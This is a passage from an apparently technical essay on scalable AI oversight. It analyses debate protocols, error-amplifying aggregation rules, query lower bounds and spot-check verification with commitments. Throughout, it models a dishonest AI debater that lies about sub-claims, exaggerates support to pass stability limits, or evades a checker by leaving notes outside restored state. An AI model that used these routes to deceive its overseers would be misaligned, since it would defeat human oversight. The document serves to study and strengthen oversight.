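| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 0.000005 | 0.000000000005 |

Estimating a proportion to within t takes on the order of 1/t² random samples, so at depth 10 a rule with K = 2 needs about a million times as many samples per sub-claim as a rule with K = 1. But a K slightly above 1 does little harm. If K is 1 + 1/d, the error grows by a factor of less than 2.72 over all d levels.

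For plain sums of q parts, K^d equals q^d, the number of sub-claims at the lowest level. The tolerance is then ε divided by the number of sub-claims, much as the knapsack scheme divides by the number of items. This is practical when the algorithm has to read every item anyway, but much less attractive for debate, which is meant for trees too large for anyone to go through.

Rounding at every level adds new errors. Splitting d times involves d + 1 roundings, and with K = 1 their errors add up, so each rounding can use a tolerance of ε/(d + 1). Chen and colleagues do something similar when they merge many approximate tables in pairs. A million tables need about 20 rounds of merging, so each merge can use a twentieth of the total tolerance, up to constant factors.

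### Rules that magnify errors

Suppose an argument is an AND of 100 steps, meaning it holds only if every step does. If a judge checks each step with 99% accuracy and the errors are independent, the judge gets all 100 right only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To get all 100 right 99% of the time, the judge must be right about each step 99.99% of the time.

Under the AND rule, this judge rejects a sound argument 63% of the time, which is a serious completeness problem. There is hardly any soundness problem, because the judge accepts an argument with exactly one false step only if it misses that step and makes no mistake on the other 99, which happens about 0.4% of the time.

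Parity has both problems. In some economic arguments, for example, a tax lowers one quantity, which raises another, and so on, so the direction of the final effect depends on whether the number of reversals is odd or even. One misjudged link always reverses the conclusion, and a second restores it. With 100 links and the same judge, the conclusion is right about 57% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, ρ, to measure how hard it can be to find a verdict-changing error among the sub-claims.

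A cut-off can turn a small rounding error into a wrong verdict. If the pass mark is 0.70, the social science report passes with its exact score of 0.703 but fails with its rounded score of 0.685. The pass-or-fail verdict has no Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change in the score can flip it. But a report whose exact score is 0.80 can't drop below 0.775 through rounding, so it still passes. A judge could therefore start with coarse scores and refine them only if the total lands within 0.025 of the pass mark. This would save less time with a debater who only needs to pass, and so has no reason to produce work far above the mark.

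Reviewers may also give a single finding a veto. They can reject a report for fabricated data, for example, however good the rest is. In an equal-weight average over 400 claims, getting one claim completely wrong moves the score by 0.0025, but if that claim carries a veto, the same mistake decides the verdict. If only a few claims carry a veto, the judge can take them out of the average and check them to a much stricter standard. The rule becomes an AND again if all 400 claims carry one.

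Some evidence matters only in combination with other evidence. Suppose one change to a program adds a function that opens any file it is given, and another passes text from a public web form to that function. Each change looks harmless, but together they let strangers read private files. A reviewer who scores the changes separately and adds the scores will get a low total. More precise scores won't fix this, because adding them leaves out the interaction between the changes. Checking all combinations takes a lot of compute, since 400 claims form 79,800 pairs. But a debate can handle this case if the opponent finds the right pair and points it out, because the judge can then look at the two changes together.

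### Rules that keep errors small

Multiplication amplifies errors less than the AND example suggests, if errors are measured as percentages. Small percentage errors in the factors roughly add, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If an estimate multiplies ten factors and each is at most 1% too high, the product is at most 10.5% too high. To keep the product within 5%, each factor must be within about 0.5%.

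This stops working when a factor is zero, because zero has no logarithm and no percentage error can describe the gap between zero and a positive number. If a $10 billion accident is impossible, the expected loss is zero, but a probability estimate of 0.001 makes it $10 million. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 can cause the opposite mistake by turning a true probability of 0.02 into zero, which removes an expected loss of $200 million.

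The minimum, maximum and median never enlarge the largest input error. Suppose every score moves by at most 0.01. The lowest score rises by at most 0.01, and no score falls more than 0.01 below the old minimum, so the minimum moves by at most 0.01. Similar arguments cover the maximum and the median. All three rules have K = 1, so errors in the scores do not grow, however many levels use these rules.

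Replacing an AND with the score of the weakest step usually overstates the probability that every step holds. If 100 independent steps each hold with probability 0.99, the minimum is 0.99, while the probability that they all hold is 0.37. The two are equal only if the weakest step fails whenever any other step does.

A rule that copes well with small errors everywhere may still cope badly with one large error, as this comparison for 100 scores between 0 and 1 shows:

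| Rule | Every score off by up to 0.01 | One score completely wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | moves by at most 0.01 | moves by at most 0.01 |
| Median | moves by at most 0.01 | moves no further than the next score in order |
| Minimum or maximum | moves by at most 0.01 | can move by 1 |
| Product | can move by 0.63 | can move by 1 |
| Average with a pass mark | can flip if the average is within 0.01 of the mark | can flip if the average is within 0.01 of the mark |

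Majority votes can even make errors smaller, as long as the errors are independent. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, analyse trees in which the results of such votes feed into further votes, and messages between levels sometimes get corrupted. They prove that a weak signal either grows from level to level until it settles at a fixed accuracy or fades until the final vote is no better than chance, with a sharp threshold between the two cases.

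In Liu and colleagues' model, the threshold for votes among three voters with independent errors is a corruption rate of one in six. At a rate of 5%, if the voters at the bottom are right 55% of the time, the final vote is right 97% of the time after ten levels, and more levels can raise this only to about 99%. At a rate of 20%, even if the voters at the bottom are right 90% of the time, the final vote is right only 61% of the time after ten levels. The improvement is smaller when voters share errors. Liu and colleagues tested the threshold in simulations. The simulations follow the model's assumptions, so they do not show how closely groups of real AI systems would match it.

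### Problems that stay hard when the numbers are small

The knapsack scheme needs both harmless rounding and a fast exact method for small numbers, and many problems have no such method. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. It is *strongly NP-hard* if this remains true when all the numbers in the input are small (at most polynomial in the length of the input). Knapsack is NP-hard only because its values and weights can be very large.

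By a standard theorem, a strongly NP-hard problem has no FPTAS unless P = NP, provided that the quantity to optimise is always a whole number of at most polynomial size. The proof chooses a tolerance ε small enough to keep the error below 1. For example, if the best value is at most 4,950, an FPTAS with ε = 1/5,000 has an error of less than 1, so its answer is exact because the values are whole numbers. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε, and 1/ε is polynomial here, so the FPTAS would solve the hard problem exactly in polynomial time.

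One example is the quadratic knapsack problem, in which each pair of items can bring an extra profit if the selection includes both. Galli, Martello and Toth (2025), in *The quadratic knapsack problem*, trace it to applications such as choosing where to build freight terminals, where a service earns revenue only if both of its terminals exist. They show that it is strongly NP-hard through the clique problem, such as deciding whether a group of 100 people includes k who all know each other. In the matching knapsack problem, every person has a weight of 1, the weight limit is k, and each pair who know each other brings a profit of 1. A selection earns k(k − 1)/2 exactly when it consists of k people who all know each other. The total profit is never more than 4,950, the number of pairs among 100 people, so the theorem applies.

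Rounding would cause little error in a quadratic knapsack. With 100 items, there are up to 5,050 profits, counting single items and pairs, so rounding each down to a multiple of ε/5,050 times the largest profit would lower the total by at most ε times that profit. But in the clique problem every profit is already 0 or 1, so rounding doesn't make the best selection any easier to find.

Accepting an approximate answer may not help much either. Galli and colleagues report that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best profit, even when all weights are equal. They base this on results by Khot that rule out a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) for several graph problems. Ruling out a PTAS alone does not rule out every constant fraction, so the stronger claim needs more support than the survey gives. For n items, the best general algorithm it lists guarantees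 a profit within a factor of roughly n^0.4 of the best, which is about six for 100 items, ignoring constants.

The problem becomes easier when few parts interact. The items form a graph in which a line joins any two that share a profit. *Approximation of the Quadratic Knapsack Problem* (2013) gives an FPTAS for graphs of bounded treewidth, which are close to trees, and a PTAS for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines. In a tree-like graph, an algorithm can finish one region and carry forward only a short summary of how it connects to the rest. A report has this kind of structure if its sections depend on each other only through a few shared results, but not if any two claims may interact.

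In debate, the debaters do most of this hard work, as they did in the dispute about primes. The judge only has to add up the weights and profits of the selections that Alice and Bob propose.

Galli and colleagues cite a proof that if profits can be negative, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any fixed approximation ratio unless P = NP. In ordinary judgements too, small percentage errors in the parts can become large errors in the total when benefits and harms nearly cancel. If a policy has benefits of 1,000 and harms of 990, the net benefit is 10, but errors of up to 1% in each figure can put the estimate anywhere from −9.9 to 29.9.

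### Woeginger's conditions

Woeginger (2001), in *When does a dynamic programming formulation guarantee the existence of an FPTAS?*, identified a large class of problems for which approximation works. Dynamic programs for these problems handle the input one item at a time and keep a set of *states*, each a short list of numbers that describes a partial solution. The number of states can grow exponentially. *Evolutionary Algorithms and Dynamic Programming* (2013) describes how trimming prevents this. The algorithm replaces states that are close to each other with a single representative, so the number of states grows only polynomially.

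Suppose a manager wants to divide tasks between two reviewers so that the busier one finishes as early as possible. A state consists of the two workloads so far. Two states are close if each workload differs by at most a factor r, slightly above 1. In general, each number in a state has a *degree* D and may differ by at most a factor r^D, so a number with degree 0 has to match exactly. *Asymmetric Number Partitioning with Splitting and Interval Targets* (2022) uses such degrees to obtain FPTASs for scheduling problems.

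In their simpler form, Woeginger's conditions are:

- Every step keeps close states close. If a reviewer's workload is 100 hours in one state and 101 in another, the gap is 1%. After both receive the same 50-hour task, it is about 0.7%.
- Close states have close final values. More precisely, the values differ by at most a factor r^G, where G is fixed for the problem. For the larger of two workloads, G = 1.
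- Each step and the final value are quick to compute, and each step has only polynomially many options. The numbers in a state have at most polynomially many digits, and any number that has to match exactly can take only polynomially many values.

Trimming introduces another factor of r at each step, so after n steps the surviving states are within a factor of r^n of the originals. With 100 tasks and ε = 0.1, setting r = 1 + ε/(2n) = 1.0005 keeps the final value within about 5%. For workloads between one and a billion minutes, the algorithm then has to distinguish about 41,000 intervals instead of a billion possible values. If each step doubled existing errors, the K^d problem would return, and 100 steps would require a precision of about one part in 10^31.

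Changing the objective can break the second condition. Suppose the manager wants to minimise the squared difference between the workloads. The states (500, 500) and (500, 505) are close, but their values are 0 and 25, and no factor turns 0 into 25. This version has no FPTAS unless P = NP, because an FPTAS would have to return exactly zero whenever an equal division exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

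A hard limit, like the ten hours in the knapsack example, is a cut-off inside the program, so a small difference in hours can decide whether another check fits. If two partial selections take 9.8 and 9.9 hours, a further check of 0.2 hours fits only after the shorter one. A more general version of the conditions handles this by always keeping the shortest selection in each group, since any check that fits after a longer selection also fits after the shortest. This method fails with two limits, such as hours and money, because the selection that uses the fewest hours may not use the least money. Knapsack with two limits has no FPTAS unless P = NP.

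The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The problem of scheduling jobs so that their completion times vary as little as possible violates the condition on final values, but researchers have found FPTASs for it by other methods.

These conditions limit how much a small error in one step can change the next step and the final value. Adding non-negative numbers is one way to meet them, but the verdict doesn't have to be a sum. Taking a maximum also meets them.

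An argument in words can fail the test at a single step. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), most computations in practice will have at least one such step. A debater might first spell out what the question means and then present several pieces of evidence, and an error in the first part "could doom the whole computation". If the social science report uses the wrong definition of unemployment, its conclusion can be wrong even if all 400 claims are correct as stated. The theorems on prover-estimator debate assume that everyone knows where these sensitive steps are, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in natural language.

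AISI suggests looking for a counterpart to error correction in computing, which uses redundancy to compute reliably with unreliable parts. In an argument, the redundancy would come from several independent pieces of evidence for the same claim. But it is hard to tell whether evidence is independent, and an AI system could supply many pieces that only appear to be, such as ten studies that all rely on the same faulty dataset.

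## How many checks does a layered argument need?

When a debate splits a claim several times, the judge decides only one of the sub-claims at the bottom. If the original claim is false, the judge can discover this only if Bob picks a false sub-claim at every level. With unlimited computing power, he always knows which one to pick. Li and colleagues assume that he may have no idea, and let him pick at random with probabilities that suit the aggregation rule. They calculate how many attempts he then needs, and prove that under certain assumptions about the judge, no other method needs far fewer.

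### How well an error can hide

Suppose Alice has split a claim into q sub-claims and answered each one. A set of sub-claims is *sensitive* if reversing her answers on exactly that set would reverse the verdict on the claim. If her verdict is wrong, her wrong answers must form a sensitive set, because correcting all of them gives the right verdict. So to argue for a wrong verdict, Alice has to lie about every sub-claim in some sensitive set, and Bob has to find one of the sub-claims in that set.

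This can be described as a game. Alice chooses a sensitive set, and Bob chooses one sub-claim without knowing which set she chose. Bob wins if his sub-claim is in Alice's set. If both play as well as possible, he wins with probability 1/ρ, where ρ is the *fractional block sensitivity* ("block" is the technical word for a sensitive set). A larger ρ therefore means that Alice's set is harder to hit.

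The formal definition is a linear program, which is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums. It gives every sensitive set S a weight w_S ≥ 0 and maximises the total weight, provided that the weights of the sets containing any given sub-claim add up to at most 1. The largest possible total is ρ. Alice can divide the weights by ρ and use the results as probabilities for choosing her set. Each sub-claim is then false with probability at most 1/ρ, so a single check by Bob finds a false one with probability at most 1/ρ, whichever sub-claim he checks.

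Bob's side of the game is the *dual* of this program, a second linear program with the same optimal value, ρ. It gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i ≥ 0 and minimizes the total weight, provided that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. If Bob uses the optimal weights and picks sub-claim i with probability t_i/ρ, he hits any given sensitive set with probability at least 1/ρ.

In a majority vote among three sub-claims, all answered "true", reversing any two answers reverses the verdict, so the smallest sensitive sets are the three pairs. A weight of 1/2 on each sub-claim gives every pair a total of 1, so ρ is at most 3/2. A weight of 1/2 on each pair gives every sub-claim a total of 1, so ρ is also at least 3/2. If two of the three answers are lies, Bob finds one with probability 2/3.

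If the weights had to be whole numbers, the two programs would give different measures. The first would give ordinary block sensitivity, the largest number of sensitive sets no two of which share a member (*Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, 2026). Here that is 1, since any two pairs overlap. The dual would give the size of the smallest group of sub-claims that includes at least one member of every sensitive set (*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates*, 2016). Here that is 2, the number of answers a judge must confirm to be certain of the verdict. Fractional block sensitivity lies between the two and is the relevant measure for a judge who accepts a small chance of error. Kulkarni and Tal (2016) report in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* that it equals, up to a constant factor, the number of places a randomised checker must inspect to test a claimed set of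 answers.

### Majority, AND and parity

Now suppose a claim about a modelling assumption holds if at least 50 of 99 published papers support it. Alice says that 66 do. The verdict changes only if at least 17 of those 66 answers are wrong, which would leave 49 supporting papers. Correcting a wrong "no" answer would only add support.

Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Every sensitive set contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Arranging the 66 papers in a circle shows that no smaller total works. The circle has 66 stretches of 17 neighbours, and each paper is in 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 on each stretch meets the condition of the first program, and the total is again 66/17. Li and colleagues give ρ = 4 for a two-thirds majority, which is the limit as the number of papers grows.

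If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single wrong answer reverses the verdict. Every one of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. In general, when she claims m supporting papers, ρ is m/(m − 49):

| Papers claimed to support | Errors needed to reverse the verdict | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

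The AND rule can be much more sensitive to errors. If a claim needs all 99 sub-claims to be true and Alice says they all are, each sub-claim is a sensitive set by itself and ρ is 99. But if she says that the claim is false because three of the sub-claims are false, ρ is only 1. Reversing that verdict requires reversing exactly those three answers, so if the verdict is wrong, all three are lies and Bob can expose one by checking any of them. The sensitivity thus depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. Under parity, any single error reverses the verdict, so ρ is 99 whatever she answers.

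Bob's weights matter most when the sub-claims differ in importance. Suppose the claim needs the same majority of papers and also requires that the main dataset is genuine. The dataset gets a weight of 1 and each of the 66 papers still gets 1/17, for a total of 83/17, or about 4.9. Bob therefore examines the dataset with probability 17/83, about 20%, and any particular paper with probability 1/83. If he chose evenly among the 67 sub-claims, he would catch a fabricated dataset only 1.5% of the time. Each veto like this one, the kind that made averages unreliable in the previous section, adds 1 to ρ if the rule specifies where the veto is, so thirty vetoes would add 30.

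ρ is also a kind of Lipschitz constant, with probabilities of error as the inputs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the verdict has at most a ρ·ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. They prove that this holds exactly when the fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. If each paper has a 1% chance of being misjudged, the verdict on 66 supporting papers out of 99 is wrong at most 3.9% of the time, even if the errors always come together. For the AND of 99 true sub-claims, the bound is 99%.

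### One round of the protocol

Before the debate, the parties fix the aggregation rule, the depth d and a limit on ρ, for example 4. Alice states her answer to the original claim. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each of them. Under the rule, these answers must give the answer she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program for the rule and her answers. If ρ is above the limit, she loses.
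3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the dual weights. It becomes the current claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave to it.

After d rounds the judge answers the one remaining claim, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

Suppose only 49 papers support the modelling assumption, so the claim about it is false. Alice could claim 50 by lying about a single paper, which would be very hard to detect, but then ρ is 50 and she loses at step 2. To get under the limit of 4, she has to claim at least 66 papers, which means lying about 17. Bob picks one of the 66, say paper 41, and has a 17 in 66 chance of picking a lie. In the next round, Alice might split "paper 41 supports the assumption" into 99 re-analyses of the paper's data and say that 66 of them confirm its result. If paper 41 doesn't support the assumption, she has to lie about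 at least 17 of these too. Bob picks one, and after two rounds the judge has to look at only a single re-analysis.

The protocol also needs a safeguard against bad splits, such as a list of 99 papers that Alice has chosen from 400 because they suit her. Li and colleagues require that the rule accept a split only if right answers to the sub-claims give the right answer to the claim. The rule may reject a valid split that is hard to verify, and a debater loses if the rule rejects their split. The formal model defines the rule to meet this requirement, but in practice somebody has to judge whether a list of papers is fair. The count of judge calls below excludes those judgements.

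### The chance of catching a false claim

Let ρ now stand for the agreed limit. Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer at some level and passes both checks. She must have answered at least one sub-claim wrongly, since right answers to all of them would have given the right answer to the claim. Her wrong answers form a sensitive set, so their dual weights add up to at least 1, while the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.

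Alice is then defending a wrong answer one level down, and the same argument applies there, whatever happened earlier. The probabilities multiply over d levels, so she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, either by failing a check or by reaching the judge with a wrong answer. The bound holds for every strategy, even if she decides how to split each sub-claim only after Bob picks it.

For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this guarantees a chance of only 1 in 64, so the debaters have to play many times. An honest Alice whose splits stay within the limit never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. A dishonest Alice survives k runs with probability at most (1 − 1/ρ^d)^k. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), this is at most e^(−k/ρ^d), which falls to δ when

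k = ρ^d · ln(1/δ).

With ρ = 4 and δ = 1%, this formula gives the following numbers, next to the number of sub-claims at the bottom of a tree of width 99:

| Depth d | Sub-claims at the bottom (99^d) | Guaranteed chance per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 74 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 295 |
| 5 | 9,509,900,499 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,716 |

Each run uses at most one judge call. At depth 5, the judge answers one in every two million of the questions in a complete check. The runs can happen in parallel, so a developer waits only for d rounds of argument and one judgement.

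The number of runs needed depends heavily on the margin at each level. If Alice can show 80 supporting sub-claims out of 99 at every level instead of 66, the runs needed at depth 3 fall from 270 to 80. With 55, they rise to 3,548. With 50, the formula gives 575,647 runs, more than half the number of sub-claims at the bottom. For an AND with all answers true, it gives about 4.5 million, more than four times the number of checks needed to check everything once. Drawing sub-claims at random with repeats allowed is wasteful when ρ is close to q.

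### A matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that choosing questions more cleverly cannot reduce the number of oracle queries much. They merge the judge and an honest Bob into one checker, who sees the whole tree of sub-claims, can talk to Alice without limit, and can choose each query after hearing the previous answers. If every split in the tree has fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the right answers, a checker that errs with probability at most δ needs at least (1 − 2δ)·ρ^d queries.

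The proof relies on a sensitive set of sub-claims that the checker is unlikely to query. Suppose the original claim is true and the checker makes at most m queries. Its probabilities of querying each sub-claim at the bottom of the tree then add up to at most m, so some sensitive set of these sub-claims must have a combined probability of at most m/ρ^d. Reversing the oracle's answers on that set makes the original claim false. The checker can detect the change only by querying a member of the set, so its probability of accepting changes by at most m/ρ^d. But a checker with error δ must accept with probability at least 1 − δ before the change and at most δ after it, so m/ρ^d must be at least 1 − 2δ.

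The hiding place can be built one level at a time. At the top of the tree, some sensitive set of sub-claims receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's queries. Below each member of that set, another sensitive set receives at most 1/ρ of the queries made there, and so on down. These fractions multiply, so after d levels the hiding place receives at most 1/ρ^d of all the queries. In *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) studied how complexity measures grow when a function's inputs are themselves outputs of functions. Li and colleagues point out that this theory leads to the same ρ^d growth.

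Ordinary block sensitivity would give the wrong growth rate. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a function of six variables whose block sensitivity is 4 at every input but grows by a factor approaching 4.5 per level when copies of the function are nested. The three-way votes from earlier are a simpler example. If every answer in a tree with d levels of such votes is "true", Bob's guaranteed chance is (2/3)^d, which is less than 2% after ten levels. Yet the block sensitivity stays at 1 however deep the tree is, which would wrongly suggest that one check is always enough.

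For ρ = 4 and δ = 1%, the lower bound is 16 queries at depth 2, 63 at depth 3 and 1,004 at depth 5. The protocol uses about 4.7 times as many. Its query count grows with ρ and d at the same rate as the lower bound, but it also rises with ln(1/δ), while the lower bound hardly changes as δ shrinks. Some rules can be checked without the ln(1/δ) factor. For a single AND of 99 sub-claims, for instance, 99 judge calls give certainty.

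The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The bottom questions are all different. If all 99 parts of an AND ask the same thing, one query settles them.
- The judge is a black box, and an answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. Real judgements are often connected. A reader who rejects one paper because of a faulty dataset will reject ten others that use the same data, so a checker who knows this can learn about eleven papers from one question.
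- The tree is fixed. The introduction to the paper describes the bound as applying to the best way of splitting a claim, but the theorem concerns one given tree, and says nothing about what Alice could save by finding a better one.

Talking to Alice for longer doesn't reduce the number of queries either. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* cites a result by Raz and colleagues that a checker who can exchange any number of messages with a prover needs as many queries as one who receives a single message. Extra rounds can help a debate reach smaller sub-claims, but the checker still has to look at the evidence.

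The lower bound counts Bob's queries together with the judge's, so it does not imply that a human must answer ρ^d questions. If Bob can predict the judge's answers accurately, a single human judgement can be enough, as in doubly-efficient debate but with much less work for the machines. Bob could play the 295 runs at depth 3, compare Alice's final answer in each with his own prediction, and send the human judge only one case where they differ, leaving the rest of the checking to machines. However, any lie goes unnoticed if Bob mispredicts the judge's answer to that question.

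### An approximation scheme in δ, but not in depth

Taking one protocol for each δ gives an approximation scheme for oversight, as defined in the first section, for the class of claims that Alice can split within the limit. It uses ρ^d·ln(1/δ) judge calls, and the example of sampled papers is the case d = 1.

Raising accuracy takes relatively little compute. At depth 3 with ρ = 4, lowering δ from 1% to 0.1% takes 148 more runs, and each further tenfold reduction adds about the same number.

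Depth adds the most compute, because each extra level multiplies the number of runs by ρ. Adding a fourth level raises the number of runs from 295 to 1,179. With three levels, 1,179 runs would bring δ down to one in a hundred million.

Theorists usually let the depth grow with the logarithm of the problem's size n. If d = log₂ n and ρ = 4, then ρ^d is n², so the number of judge calls stays polynomial. If the depth grew in proportion to n, the number of calls would be exponential. One can also compare the number of calls with N = q^d, the number of sub-claims at the bottom. For width 99 and ρ = 4, ρ^d is about N^0.3, so a claim that rests on a million small judgements needs only a few hundred judge calls. When 50 of the 99 answers are true, the exponent is 0.85. For an AND it is 1, so sampling doesn't reduce the number of calls.

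Splitting an AND into smaller pieces doesn't avoid this. Alice could repeatedly halve a chain of 128 steps instead of dividing it into 128 parts at once. Each split is then an AND of two parts, with ρ = 2, but reaching a single step takes seven levels, and the factors of 2 multiply to 2^7 = 128.

### What Alice and Bob have to do

Bob's job is easier than in the original debate proposal, where he had to work out which of Alice's sub-claims was false. Here he only needs to understand how her argument fits together, because the dual program uses the rule and the answers she has given. The guarantee therefore holds even when finding the false sub-claim would be too hard for either debater.

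Solving the dual program can still take work. The majority example has more than 10^15 sensitive sets of 17 papers, but Bob can ignore their number because the papers are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same weight. If some papers count for more votes than others, he has to test whether the proposed weights cover every sensitive set, which he does by looking for the set with the smallest total weight that would swing the vote. This is a knapsack problem, since the papers left out of the set should have as much total weight as possible without their votes exceeding a limit. Dynamic programming solves it quickly if the numbers of votes are small. For an arbitrary rule there may be no such shortcut, and Li and colleagues assume that the parties agree on a simple rule.

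Alice has to do more than the judge, because she must find a suitable split at every level and know the right answer to each sub-claim in it, including those that Bob never picks. At width 99 and depth 3, that is 297 answers per run, or up to 87,615 over 295 runs. The judge answers about 3,300 times fewer questions than in a complete check, but Alice answers only about 11 times fewer. At depth 5, she gives at most 2.3 million answers, compared with 9.5 billion sub-claims at the bottom level.

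Honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other one does. An honest Alice wins every run even if Bob doesn't follow the prescribed odds, and a Bob who follows them gets his guaranteed chance against any Alice. Prover-estimator debate handles the same class of problems, but its guarantee is weaker because Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect their stronger condition to make training more stable, though they don't test this.

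### Claims the protocol refuses to judge

If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the modelling assumption, the claim is true but Alice cannot defend it, because an honest count gives ρ = 50 and she loses at step 2. She can't safely defend the opposite answer either. Claiming that only 49 papers support the assumption gives ρ = 50 again, and claiming 33 requires 17 lies. In such a case the protocol has reached no conclusion about the claim, so a developer would be wrong to read Alice's loss as proof that the claim is false.

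The limit also creates an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose 55 papers support the claim, which is a clear majority, but ρ is 9.2 and the limit is 4. Alice could say that 66 do and hope that Bob misses the 11 lies. With the 19 runs at depth 1 that the formula gives for δ = 1%, she succeeds about 3% of the time, whereas she would always lose by telling the truth.

Li and colleagues defend the restriction on the grounds that people should distrust an argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements. This is persuasive when a claim rests on a bare majority of papers, since misreading a few would change the result. It is less persuasive for a proof or a long calculation, where each step may be beyond serious doubt and the conclusion needs all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that their protocol has to reject such arguments because it cannot tell true ones from false ones. They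 add that Alice needs only one stable way of arguing for a claim, and that training should teach her to look for it. It is unknown whether she can find one for most questions of practical interest.

If a developer raises the limit from 4 to 10 at depth 3, Alice can defend a claim with 55 supporting sub-claims out of 99 at each level, where she previously needed 66. But the number of runs needed for δ = 1% rises from 295 to 4,606.

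Computers could also check precise arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and use debate only for fuzzier sub-claims. They call it an optimistic hope that all the relevant problems divide this way. In a social science report, Lean might be used to check the statistical derivations, and debate to check the reading of the literature. An argument about what a law requires is harder to assign to either method, because it may depend on a dozen steps all being right, each of which calls for human judgement.

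### Ways past the bound

Any protocol that needs far fewer queries has to break one of the lower bound's assumptions. Li and colleagues suggest making more use of Bob, who only samples in their protocol although he can solve the same problems as Alice. The lower bound allows Alice any strategy, so Bob might get around it by exploiting the limits on her computing power. They do not propose a way to do this.

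Li and colleagues also suggest using information about how the judge works, rather than treating the judge as a black box. A single prover can convince a weak checker of any true PSPACE claim if the checker can work with the full description of the computation. For human judgement, this would mean something like reading the code that a person's judgement runs on, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. But partial knowledge of the judge might be enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one oracle query suffices against a prover with limited computing power if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula whose values at some points constrain its values everywhere else. Any database can be extended into such an oracle, but nobody has shown that a person's judgements have a comparable structure.

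## Can random spot checks replace the second debater?

In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob only picks sub-claims at random with suitable probabilities, which a simple program could do. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen and colleagues, removes Bob. A single AI system, Alice, carries out a computation that includes many questions to the judge, and a checker tests her result with a few random judge calls. This works for *α-robust* computations, whose output stays the same even if up to a fraction α of the judge's answers change.

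### Checking a list

Suppose a company has 10,000 customer complaints, and Alice claims that most of them concern late deliveries. A person can classify any single complaint but has no time to read them all. Alice hands over a list with her classification of each one. If only 4,900 actually concern late deliveries, she must have misclassified at least 101 complaints, slightly over 1% of the total, to reach a majority.

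A random check therefore exposes a lie with probability at least α = 1%, and m independent checks all miss with probability at most (1 − α)^m. Since 0.99^459 is just under 0.01, 459 checks bring the chance of missing every lie below 1%. With a million complaints, of which 490,000 concern late deliveries, Alice would need 10,001 lies, which is just over 1% of the list, so 459 checks are still enough. The number of checks needed grows with 1/α, reaching 4,603 at α = 0.1%. α-robustness also keeps the ρ of the previous section to at most about 1/α.

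The checker could also estimate the proportion without Alice, but telling 49% from 51% with a 1% chance of error requires checking about 13,500 random complaints out of the million. Alice's list reduces that number to 459 because the checker only has to find one disagreement. The advantage disappears when the margin is wide. In the image-classifier experiment by Guan and colleagues, α was about 0.3, and they concede that the checker could have estimated the majority with about as many judge calls and no AI system. Their protocol is meant for computations that process the answers further or use earlier answers to choose later questions.

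### Holding Alice to her answers

The calculation assumes that Alice's list is fixed and that it leads to her verdict. But a checker who wants to save time can't read a million entries. If he asks only for the entries he wants to test, Alice can report each one truthfully and still announce a false total. When later questions depend on earlier answers, she can also correctly answer questions that don't follow from those earlier answers.

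The cryptographic version by Chen and colleagues prevents this in three steps:

1. Alice records every question and answer in the computation and sends a short fingerprint of the whole record. This is a *commitment*. She can later reveal any entry and show that it matches the fingerprint, but she can't feasibly find a different entry that also matches.
2. She proves, with a method that Kilian published in 1992, that she knows a record with this fingerprint that leads to her verdict and contains the questions the computation would ask. The proof is short and covers everything except whether the judge would give those answers.
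3. The checker picks 2/α entries at random, and Alice reveals them. He puts each question to the judge and compares the answers.

At α = 1%, this takes 200 checks, which miss with probability at most 13.5%. Using 459 checks would again reduce this to 1%.

Guan and colleagues replace the commitment with control over Alice's machine. Before each request, the checker restores her to the state she was in just after she fixed her record, so her reply can't depend on his other requests. This fails if she can leave notes somewhere that the checker doesn't restore. Guan and colleagues prefer to avoid cryptography partly because AI systems may find attacks on it. They cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that, if correct, would give a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. The commitment described above relies on hash functions rather than elliptic curves.

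### Proofs of proximity and checksums

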